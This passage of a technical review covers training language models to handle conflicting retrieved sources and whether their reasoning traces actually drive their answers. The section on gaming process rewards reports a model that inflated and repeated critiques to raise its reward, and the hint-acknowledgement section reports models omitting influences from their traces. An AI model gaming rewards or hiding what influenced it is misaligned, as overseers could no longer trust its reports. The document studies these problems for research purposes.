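KCR must be given the opposing answer. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to look for reasons to reject its own candidate answers. During long web searches, a Searcher proposes answers and a Falsifier separately searches for evidence against each one. The Falsifier returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with its sources and suggestions for further searches. The Searcher then revises its notes and continues.

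In one case, the question described an Indian athlete born before independence who had won gold in a capital city. The Searcher proposed Joseph G. Abraham. The Falsifier rejected him because he was born after independence and had won in Guangzhou, and the Searcher then found the right person, Tulsidas Balaram. On the Saturn question, a Falsifier trying to refute the answer 274 could search for later discoveries and find the official count.

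Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on successful searches. Reinforcement learning then combines rewards at three levels:

advantage = λ₁ · (answer reward) / √K + λ₂ · (stage reward) + λ₃ · (turn reward).

The λs are weights that add up to 1, and K is the number of stages in the search. The answer reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The stage reward gives credit to the stages that led to an intermediate fact the question requires. For the turn reward, a language model rates each action as harmful (0), neutral (1/3), useful (2/3) or critical (1). Finding a contradiction or resolving conflicting evidence can earn a high rating.

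Unlike GRPO, the system doesn't subtract the group's average reward. All the attempts at a hard question often fail, and about 66% of the groups had identical rewards. Rating individual actions gives the model something to learn from in those groups.

The trained model was Qwen3.5-4B. These are average scores over five search benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untuned, without the Falsifier | 51.8 |
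| Untuned, with the Falsifier | 55.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without stage or turn rewards | 60.1 |
| Full method | 64.7 |
| Full method with the Falsifier removed | 52.8 |

Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Scores rose by about four points only when the reward also covered the steps. This is a clearer comparison than KCR's, although Dou and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs. The benchmarks test difficult searches in general, so part of the gain may come from better searching rather than better handling of conflicts.

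The reward may also encourage unnecessary work, because a neutral action still earns a third of a point. The full method scored 3.5 points higher than a version that used GRPO-style advantages, but it made 63.6 searches per question instead of 47.7. Dou and colleagues interpret the increase as more persistent exploration, but some of the extra searches may have earned a reward only because they did no harm.

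*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deals with conflicts between a model's memory and the information it retrieves. The model lists remembered and retrieved information separately and identifies which it is using. It receives a small bonus if its answer matches the source it identified. Its reasoning lacked support in the supplied information in 4.1% of cases, versus 16.1% for a comparable search agent.

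Most of that drop came from listing memory separately, which brought the rate down to 6.8% without the bonus. Part of it may come from how the judge defines supported reasoning, which is reasoning that uses facts from the information block. In SOAR, that block includes the model's own memories. The further drop from 6.8% to 4.1% is better evidence that the bonus helps, since both versions use the same layout.

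The bonus depends on whether the model's declaration is accurate, not on whether the model chose the right source. A model that declares "external" and copies 274 from the news report would earn the bonus. Huang and colleagues leave conflicts between web sources to future work.

### How models game process rewards

*DeepSeekMath-V2* described how a proof verifier could earn its reward while inventing flaws. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports actual reward gaming during training. The researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant points, but the model eventually began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers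 then changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first.

A model trained to reconcile sources could similarly cite extra pages to pass CSEG's second layer, or describe a trivial disagreement so that its answer appears to acknowledge a conflict. Tracking the process and answer rewards together can reveal the problem, since a rising process reward with falling accuracy is a clear warning. CSEG's experiment had no answer reward, so this comparison wasn't possible.

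One safeguard is to pay the process reward only when the answer is right. *LexiHorizon* (2026) does this for search effort by multiplying the bonus by the accuracy reward, so extra searches earn nothing if the answer scores zero. For the Saturn question, a developer could use

reward = correctness × (1 + grounding).

The answer 293 with one good citation would earn 1 × (1 + 1/6), or about 1.17. The answer 274 would earn 0 no matter how many pages the model cited. In KCR, the same rule would remove the two points that a consistent argument earns when it reaches the wrong answer.

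With this safeguard, if every attempt at a hard question is wrong, every reward is zero, and the model gets no credit for a useful step such as noticing that a page is a copy. FALCA's turn rewards are meant to help with this. The rule also requires a known answer, which real debates don't have. For those questions, a developer could reward responses that present both sides.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

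Reinforcement learning needs a good scoring rule, just as supervised fine-tuning needs good traces. A wrong verdict in a training trace gives the model one bad example, but a flawed reward can affect every question because the model keeps producing whatever earns points. Rewarding only the outcome can also increase a model's reliance on source labels, as the TrustSwap test showed for one model.

Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on eight GPUs, but GRPO used 32 GPUs for about 29 hours on the 4B model, or roughly 930 GPU hours. Training the answering model then required about 300,000 scoring calls to the judge. KCR used less compute, about 72 GPU hours for a 7B model, because software computed its rewards, though it still needed another language model to extract the chains.

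Reinforcement learning also works only if the model already shows the desired behavior sometimes. The untuned Qwen3-4B cited a source in 5.5% of its answers when it reasoned first. Given eight attempts at each question, it produced at least one citation for only 25.4% of the questions. With groups of eight answers, about three quarters of the groups would therefore contain no citation to reinforce. A few fine-tuning examples can directly teach the model to cite.

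That is a good reason to combine the methods, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results for both the CSEG judge and FALCA. But reinforcement learning may not always add more than better fine-tuning data would. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on candidate answers from debates, and in one of their tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than GRPO but lower than another method, Knowledgeable-R1.

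A developer with labelled traces could use the labels as rewards. After fine-tuning on the three-stage format, the model would write its own traces and be rewarded for correct verdicts, the right conflict type and a correct answer. Simple software could compare the labels, leaving the model free to choose its own wording and order. In the Saturn example, this would reward the model for marking the Jupiter snippet as irrelevant, a step that KCR's coherence score can't detect. None of these experiments tested such a reward, and any errors in the labels would carry over into it.

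## Does the answer depend on what the trace says?

Training a model to write good traces can improve its answers even if the answers don't depend on the traces. Suppose a model writes that the official count has the latest date and then answers 293. The output would look the same whether the model chose the number by comparing dates or settled on 293 first and then wrote the kind of explanation it had learned to write.

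To find out whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to change something, such as the trace itself, and see whether the answer changes too. Checking the trace against the snippets isn't enough, because the trace can give a sound argument for 293 that the model never used.

| Change | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Train on wrong traces with correct answers | Does the model learn from the content of the traces? |
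| Shorten or delete the trace before the model answers | Does the answer need the trace? |
| Substitute a trace with a different conclusion | Does the answer follow the trace or the snippets? |
| Add a hint that changes the answer | Does the trace mention the hint? |

### Training on deliberately wrong traces

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about a supplied text. Every training example had the correct answer, but some models trained without a trace, some with a correct trace, and some with a deliberately wrong one.

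Each trace named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact. One question was where else Morus Hasratyan worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace labeled the question "during" and quoted his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace gave another label and another job. After training on wrong traces, a Llama model quoted a 1959 job at a Royal Air Force college in its trace but still correctly answered with the museum.

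The researchers used three sets of questions. CoTemp QA is about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real Bing queries with passages from web pages, and bAbI consists of short reasoning puzzles. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Questions | Untuned | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 6.4 | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
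| | MARCO | 0.0 | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | bAbI | 0.0 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoTemp QA | 7.5 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| | MARCO | 1.7 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| | bAbI | 12.8 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoTemp QA | – | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |

Training on wrong traces gave better results than training on correct ones in three of the seven rows and worse results in the other four. In one of those three, Qwen on bAbI, the difference was only three questions out of 376. Correct traces gave better results with both models on MARCO, the dataset most like retrieval-augmented generation. With the largest model, wrong traces gave the worst results, though the margin could be due to chance. In three of the seven rows, training without traces worked best.

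The wrong traces may also have contained some useful facts. On CoTemp QA, the small models trained on them still quoted the right fact 57% and 74% of the time, by the researchers' score. On MARCO, they quoted it more often than the models trained on correct traces did. Alternatively, the score may have been too lenient.

The paper's headline figure is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This figure is hard to interpret because parts of the published breakdown are inconsistent with the accuracy table. For example, according to the breakdown, Llama wrote a correct trace but then gave a wrong answer on 94.76% of MARCO questions. That would leave at most 5.24% answered correctly, but the table lists 33.7%.

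The accuracy table shows that a model can answer well after writing a bad trace. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that such models learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning. The training loss encourages this when the trace never points to the correct answer, because the model can then lower −log p(y | q, D, z) only by ignoring z and finding the answer in the text. A model trained on correct traces can instead copy the answer from the fact it has just quoted, and if it quoted the wrong fact, it then copies a wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models trained on good traces ignore them.

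### The traces that readers disliked

A second experiment compared four kinds of trace on CoTemp QA. The first kind was DeepSeek-R1 traces that ended in a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini turned these into the second and third kinds, which were short summaries and explanations written after the fact. The fourth was the two-step correct trace.

The researchers fine-tuned models on each kind of trace. Separately, they showed the traces to 100 people in four groups of 25, and each group rated five examples of one kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

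| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Two-step traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in every case except Qwen3-8B, but people found these traces the hardest to follow. They rated the two-step traces the easiest to understand, and training on those gave the lowest accuracy.

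Length probably explains much of this. An R1 trace goes through a person's jobs one by one and compares the dates, while a two-step trace just states which fact matters. The longer trace gives a model more to learn from but is tedious to read, so a developer could train on long traces and show users something shorter.

### The case against calling it reasoning

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw the strongest conclusion from such results. They argue that researchers should stop calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking", because nothing guarantees that it leads logically to the answer.

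The main experiments used small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so software could check any trace the models wrote. Models trained on traces taken from other mazes were about as accurate as models trained on matching traces. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched traces, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than its meaning. Models trained on complex mazes also wrote extremely long traces for spaces without walls, so trace length is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

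Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely whether or not a person can make sense of the trace. They accept that some traces can be read as reasoning but consider this accidental, so they want users to check the answer itself.

Their summary of the question-answering experiment mentions that wrong traces outperformed correct ones but leaves out the cases in which wrong traces did worse. There are also good reasons not to apply the conclusion directly to conflicting sources. Most of the question-answering models had under two billion parameters, the questions took only two steps and so left little to work out, and the tasks did not require models to resolve contradictions between sources. A model can often find the museum by reading the text once, so a wrong trace does little harm. Recognizing that two pages draw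 on the same source and that a third has a newer count takes more work.

### Harder problems need better traces

A follow-up involving some of the same researchers supports that objection. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems, using arithmetic that software can check step by step. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems took 23. These are the percentages of correct answers:

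| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem's trace | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Swapped traces didn't help. The model scored 81.7% with them and 87.6% with no trace at all. The swapped-trace average was high because many of the problems were short. On problems with 23 operations, the swapped-trace model did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. With correct traces, the score on these problems was more than three times as high as with swapped ones.

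The scrambled traces show that a trace can help a model without being readable. Scrambling turned the first sentences into a jumble of the same words and numbers, and none of the resulting traces passed the check. Light scrambling still barely reduced accuracy, presumably because most of the trace remained intact.

Even a model trained only on correct traces wrote more invalid ones as the problems got harder. Among its correct answers, 0.5% followed an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems with 23. In more than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the arithmetic was right and the text was well formed, so only a comparison with the problem revealed the error. A trace about sources could similarly give a sensible argument but attribute a date to the wrong page. If the pattern holds for sources, developers should check traces on questions harder than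 the training questions.

### Form first, content later

Reinforcement learning can make up for bad training traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) introduced errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on the altered solutions. They tested 361 versions of the training data. As the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, including zero.

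Two thirds of the corrupted versions also had a wrong final answer, so the fall in accuracy reflects training on wrong answers as well as on bad reasoning.

In a stranger result, a model fine-tuned on eight very short examples, each a single addition with a wrong sum, reached 69.3% after GRPO. Fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions before GRPO gave 60.7%, and GRPO without any fine-tuning gave 35.0%. The model could learn nothing useful about arithmetic from the eight examples, but it could learn how to lay out a trace and an answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a trace from fine-tuning and finds the reasoning that works through reinforcement learning.

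GRPO could do this because the researchers had a correct answer to every problem. Real debates have no such answer to reward, so wrong verdicts in training examples about them may do lasting harm.

The source of the traces can matter as well as their correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on correct human-written ones. The proposed reason is that text from a similar model is closer to what the trained model would write anyway.

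### When a stored trace contradicts new evidence

Changing the trace just before the model answers is a more direct test. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) took questions that require combining two facts and edited the evidence to change the answer. In one case, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. Each model wrote one trace from the original evidence and one from the edited version. The researchers kept the pairs in which each trace stated the answer supported by its own evidence, then gave the model one version of the evidence with the trace from the other.

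The models answered under two conditions. In continuation, the stored trace came after the evidence, inside the model's own thinking, and the model went straight on to the answer. In a separate call, a new request contained the question, the trace and then the evidence, with thinking turned off. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the current evidence.

| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
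|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

The six models tested with continuation repeated the stale conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of answers, even though the current evidence was in the prompt. Using a separate call increased how often answers followed the evidence by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points.

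Deleting the trace would not have revealed this difference, because a model can benefit from a trace without following it when the trace is wrong. When the trace and evidence agreed, having the trace improved accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups, differing by at most 4.7 points.

Most of the trace's value was in its last line, which usually states the conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line gave accuracy within two points of the full trace, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the full evidence was still available.

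These models clearly used what the trace said, unlike those trained on wrong traces. The difference probably comes from training. Ordinary training gives a model many examples in which the answer matches the text just before it, so the model learns to follow that text. Training on wrong traces removes this tendency. Developers can therefore change how much an answer depends on its trace.

Li and colleagues used edited evidence and kept only traces that stated an answer outright, so the rates may differ for ordinary updates. They also tested general models rather than models trained to reconcile sources.

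### A wrong verdict early in the trace

In the three-stage trace from Mishra and colleagues, the model gives a verdict on each snippet before comparing them. If it labels the official count "irrelevant" in Stage 1, Stage 2 compares only 274 and 145, and the answer is likely to be 274. The official count is still in the prompt, but the stale-trace results suggest that the model would rarely go back to it.

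Asking the model to check its work may not help. Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to check the stored trace against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. The model followed the evidence 12.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. Having it reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, raised this to 86.6%, but also increased the generated text from 77 to 145 tokens per answer.

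Prompt order also made a large difference. When the separate call put the evidence before the trace instead of after it, evidence-following on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, but only 7.2 for gpt-oss-20b. Putting the evidence last is an easy precaution, though it works less well when the evidence includes irrelevant passages. Adding such passages lowered gpt-oss-20b's evidence-following in separate calls on MuSiQue from 62.1% to 41.3%.

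Filtering the evidence before the model writes anything works even better. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% on MuSiQue with the full set of passages. Removing the distractors only at the answer stage raised this to 39.5%, and removing them before the model wrote its trace raised it to 47.0%. A system that filters out the Jupiter snippet should therefore do so before Stage 1.

A developer could let Stage 2 of a trace-trained model revise the verdicts from Stage 1, and include training examples in which it does. Nobody has tested this, and the oracle tests suggest it would help only a little, since even correct notes on every snippet improved the answers only slightly. The problem is more urgent when traces are stored. If a search assistant saved its reasoning about Saturn's moons in April 2025 and later fetched the official count, it should start again rather than continue from a trace that ends in 274.

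### Do models report what influenced them?

A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something else important that influenced it. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor. With conflicting sources, the equivalent of a hint might be a repeated passage, the order of the snippets or a number the model has memorised. For example, the model could choose 274 because it appears twice, but write only about the reliability of the New York Times.

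Reasoning models often don't mention hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned some types of hint only 25% of the time. It also reports that, for 12 open-weight models, hint-related keywords appeared in 87.5% of their thinking but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Keyword matching is crude, since a model can mention a hint without having relied on it, but the gap is large. Users who see only the final answer would miss much of what appeared in the thinking.

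Rates also vary between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than non-reasoning models, although that work tested only hints that rely on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

An omitted hint doesn't prove the rest of the trace is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected the model. In their tests, at least 80% of the traces failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced those traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In those cases, the trace had influenced the answer without mentioning the hint. A separate analysis found that such traces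 could carry part of the hint's effect.

They also sampled more traces for each question. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of the questions. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting or metadata. This supports their explanation for some hints, but a user normally sees only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models to mention hints, since that would reward the mention rather than an accurate account. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also describes the risk that rewarding a model for how its text looks can make its traces less informative.

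### Measuring how much the answer needs the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure dependence by cutting the trace short. If pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T trace tokens, their score is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between answering that way and not. If the model gives 293 a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and never changes its mind, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.2 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.2 in bits.

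Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers. A score measuring how much the answer depended on the trace fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, so on many tasks the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began the trace. On tasks where the trace mattered little, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

A second measure tests whether the trace contains enough for a reader to work out the answer. After any statement of the answer is removed from the trace, another model tries to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if both attempts give the same answer. This measure fell on 17 tasks. Fine-tuning on a few good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Rewarding the measures directly also raised them, without changing accuracy. Trace supervision may therefore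 be worthwhile for a developer who wants answers that depend on checkable reasons, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

Readers are poor at telling which steps in a trace affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of a mathematical solution and counted how often they reached the same answer. In one solution, two steps expressed similar doubts about a possible mistake, but one had no effect and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions could identify only some of the important steps. Even after training for the task, they did badly on solutions with correct answers, which are the ones a user is most likely to trust.

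*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Traces from several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. But the scores are based only on the text, so a well-written argument that the model never used could also score highly.

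### Three uses, three standards

Traces can be useful in training even when their content is poor. They can teach a format, and in the study of one-sentence explanations, a model that explained itself after answering did almost as well as one that explained first. So better results from trace training than from answer-only training don't prove that the model learned to judge sources from the verdicts. Correct verdicts still matter, because meaningful traces were far better on long problems and because a model that learns to rely on its traces will also rely on their mistakes.

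The evidence that traces work as computation is strongest for problems with many steps. Using a trace this way is also risky, because a wrong conclusion in it can outweigh evidence that is still in the prompt.

Traces are least dependable as explanations for users. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which showing people a trace or its summary made them trust the answer more, whether or not it was correct. Users need claims they can check. "The official count dates from June 2026" is useful even if the model chose 293 for another reason, whereas readers can't test "I chose this source because it was the most recent" because it is a claim about the model.

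## Designing a test of trace training

A model's scores can rise after trace training because it has learned to weigh its sources, because it has learned when to cite and refuse, or because it now writes more before answering. A test of trace training has to separate these causes.

### Eight versions of one model

| Version | Training | Compare with | What a difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
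| Untuned, short prompt | None | – | The starting point |
| Untuned, full instructions | None | Untuned, short prompt | What instructions achieve alone |
| Answers only | Final responses | Untuned, full instructions | What the model learns from the responses |
| Separate labels | Final responses, verdicts and conflict types, as separate tasks | Answers only | What the labels add |
| Full traces | Traces followed by final responses | Separate labels | What writing the judgements before the answer adds |
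| Trace turned off | Same as full traces, but the model answers directly in the test | Answers only | What the model keeps when it writes no trace |
| Shuffled verdicts | Traces with verdicts from other examples | Full traces | Whether the verdicts have to fit the snippets |
| Filler | Meaningless text as long as a trace, then the final response | Full traces | Whether content matters beyond length |

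All the trained versions should start from the same untuned model and use the same questions, snippets and final responses. The amount of training will still differ, because traces add text. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, two versions were trained on the same conversations, one with traces (27.5 billion tokens) and one without (19.6 billion). Giving the answer-only model extra passes over its data would show whether more training is enough for it to match the model trained with traces.

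Comparing a model trained on full traces with one trained on separate labels is the most informative test of the trace itself, because both learn the same verdicts and conflict types. Mishra and colleagues plan this comparison but have not run it.

*Apertus 1.5* shows why a trace-trained model needs testing with and without its trace. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on traces did better on image tasks than one trained without them when reasoning was on, but 2.2 points worse on average when it was off. The loss appeared in all three training runs. The researchers turned reasoning on or off by inserting or banning the token that opens it, because the ordinary setting did not reliably make the model reason.

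A developer can shuffle the verdicts between training examples, so that each label stays as common as before but no longer matches its snippet. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the same control. Training models to judge their confidence partway through a problem made their reasoning more efficient, but shuffling the confidence targets mostly removed or reversed the gains.

Shuffling verdicts takes more care. If 80% of snippets have one verdict and 20% another, a random shuffle leaves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the verdicts unchanged, so the developer should count how many changed. The written reasons also have to match the new verdicts, or the trace will still contain the right judgement.

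The test should include a version with meaningless filler tokens instead of a trace, because filler alone can improve accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler before the question didn't help, so it should go between the snippets and the answer, where the trace would be. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found no benefit from filler on arithmetic problems with the numbers hidden, although wordier solutions of the same length improved accuracy. Neither study used conflicting sources.

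A developer could also test a version with the reasoning in ordinary paragraphs. *TRACE-TS* (2026), which trains models to recognize human activities from sensor data, compares different formats of the same traces. Unstructured reasoning made classification worse, while steps explicitly linked to their evidence improved it.

It is worth reading a sample of each version's inputs and outputs before comparing scores. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, first measured a gain of 4.7 points from a method that selected video frames and added speech transcripts. The software had added no transcripts on two of the three test sets, and the gain disappeared when it did add them.

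### How many questions

Every version should answer the same questions. When two models are both right or both wrong on a question, it gives no evidence about which is better, so the sample size depends on how often exactly one is right. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor. Lin uses a slightly simpler version, which rearranges to

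n ≈ 7.84 × d / δ².

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the difference in accuracy the test should detect. The standard error of the measured difference is about √(d/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to reach that level 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The total is 2.80, and its square is 7.84.

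If exactly one model is right on 20% of questions (d = 0.20), detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 questions. A 10-point difference takes about 157. In Lin's comparisons, d ranged from 2.5% to 27.5%, so a small pilot is useful for estimating it.

With d at 20%, these are the smallest differences that some existing question sets could reliably detect:

| Question set | Questions | Detectable difference (points) |
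|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from Mishra and colleagues | 736 | 4.6 |
| Its questions scored for single-truth recall | 487 | 5.7 |
| Conflicting questions in the QACC test | 207 | 8.7 |
| Benchmark questions labelled as outdated information | 158 | 10.0 |
| Benchmark questions that require refusal | 128 | 11.1 |
| Benchmark questions labelled as misinformation | 37 | 20.6 |

Training on explanations gained 2.9 points on QACC's conflicting questions, a third of the smallest difference that set could reliably detect. Small sets can also reverse a result. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from a 900-question comparison with a 1.2-point difference, the difference changed sign in 35.8% of them.

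Some conclusions need more questions than the formula gives. To show that traces help 3 points more on conflicting questions than on others, a developer would need about 3,480 questions of each kind, because both gains are uncertain. Testing all seven comparisons in the table of versions, with the significance level divided by seven, raises the number of questions needed from 1,740 to about 2,770. Choosing one main comparison in advance requires fewer questions.

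Questions that share documents are not fully independent. When Kotawala allowed for similarities within subjects, the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from four to six out of nine. Lin had three questions per video, and allowing for that hardly changed the results.

Ordinary sample-size calculators assume that each model answers different questions. In Kotawala's example, adjusting their output by hand for paired questions gave a sample size of 515 with three of five tools or formulas, when the correct size was 1,028. The final analysis usually uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the test's standard and "mid-p" forms detect real differences more often than its exact conditional form.

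Two training runs on identical data can produce models of different quality, so each of the main versions needs several runs. Adding more test questions can't correct for this variation.

### What to hold out

If questions are split at random into training and test sets, the same shortcuts work in both, such as learning which outlets are usually right. Keeping whole websites out of training prevents that shortcut, but copies of a page can still end up on both sides of the split. If O'Callaghan's report on Saturn is in the training set and the Oman Observer's reprint is in the test set, the model has already seen the test snippet. All pages with the same evidence root should therefore go on the same side.

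The test should also include conflicts produced differently from those in training. For example, a developer could train a model on dated versions of Wikipedia articles and test it on live web pages. For refusal, the developer could use the defect generator from Muhamed and colleagues to train on missing facts and contradictions, then test on false premises. Each source of test questions should include some that call for an answer and some that call for refusal, so that the model can't tell from the source which to give.

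Holding out a whole conflict type from training is a harder test. A model that has never seen the label "misinformation" can't be expected to write it, but it might still reject a false page because better evidence contradicts it. The score for that type should therefore depend on the response, not the label.

### Scores to keep apart

Questions without conflict need their own score. A trace-trained model might start to report disagreements where there are none, and an average could hide this behind gains on questions with conflicting sources. Most of the extra correct answers can also come from questions without conflict, as they did in the QACC experiment.

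A test should count mistaken refusals separately because their importance depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. With the 40-word prompt, 12% of trace-trained Llama's refusals were mistaken on the benchmark, where 17% of questions were unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable and the error rates stayed the same, 35% of its refusals would be mistaken, compared with 64% for the answer-only version.

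The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a mistaken refusal. One training method in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases the choice between answering and refusing on what the model knows. But in a test that allows only the snippets as evidence, answering from memory would be an error.

Accuracy per output token should also be kept separate from accuracy. Answer-only models will nearly always score higher on it because their outputs are about a tenth as long. The amount of extra text per additional correct answer is a more useful measure. With traces, Qwen2.5-7B produced about 31,000 extra characters for each additional correct answer in single-truth recall. Llama produced more than 120,000, and its gain was small enough to be noise.

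The test should also count unfinished traces. In *Apertus 1.5*, training on traces raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points with reasoning on, but lowered scores on two tests of instruction following by 12 to 14 points, mainly because about a quarter of the traces became repetitive and never ended.

### Search agents under degraded evidence

A search agent writes its own queries, so different versions of the agent will usually retrieve different documents. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a simulator to control the quality of what agents find. For each query, a language model writes one short document. The tester sets the probability that the document looks trustworthy, that it is relevant and that its facts are right.

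The researchers tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, which is harder. In one scenario, every document was good on all three properties. In each of the other six, the share of documents that were good on one property fell to 50% or 0%. Each of the 33,600 runs ended with a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention, no final answer, or the system reaching the limit of 100 searches.

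Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then wrong ones:

| System | All good | None look trustworthy | None relevant | None factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |
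| DR-Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 | 40.9 / 20.5 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 |
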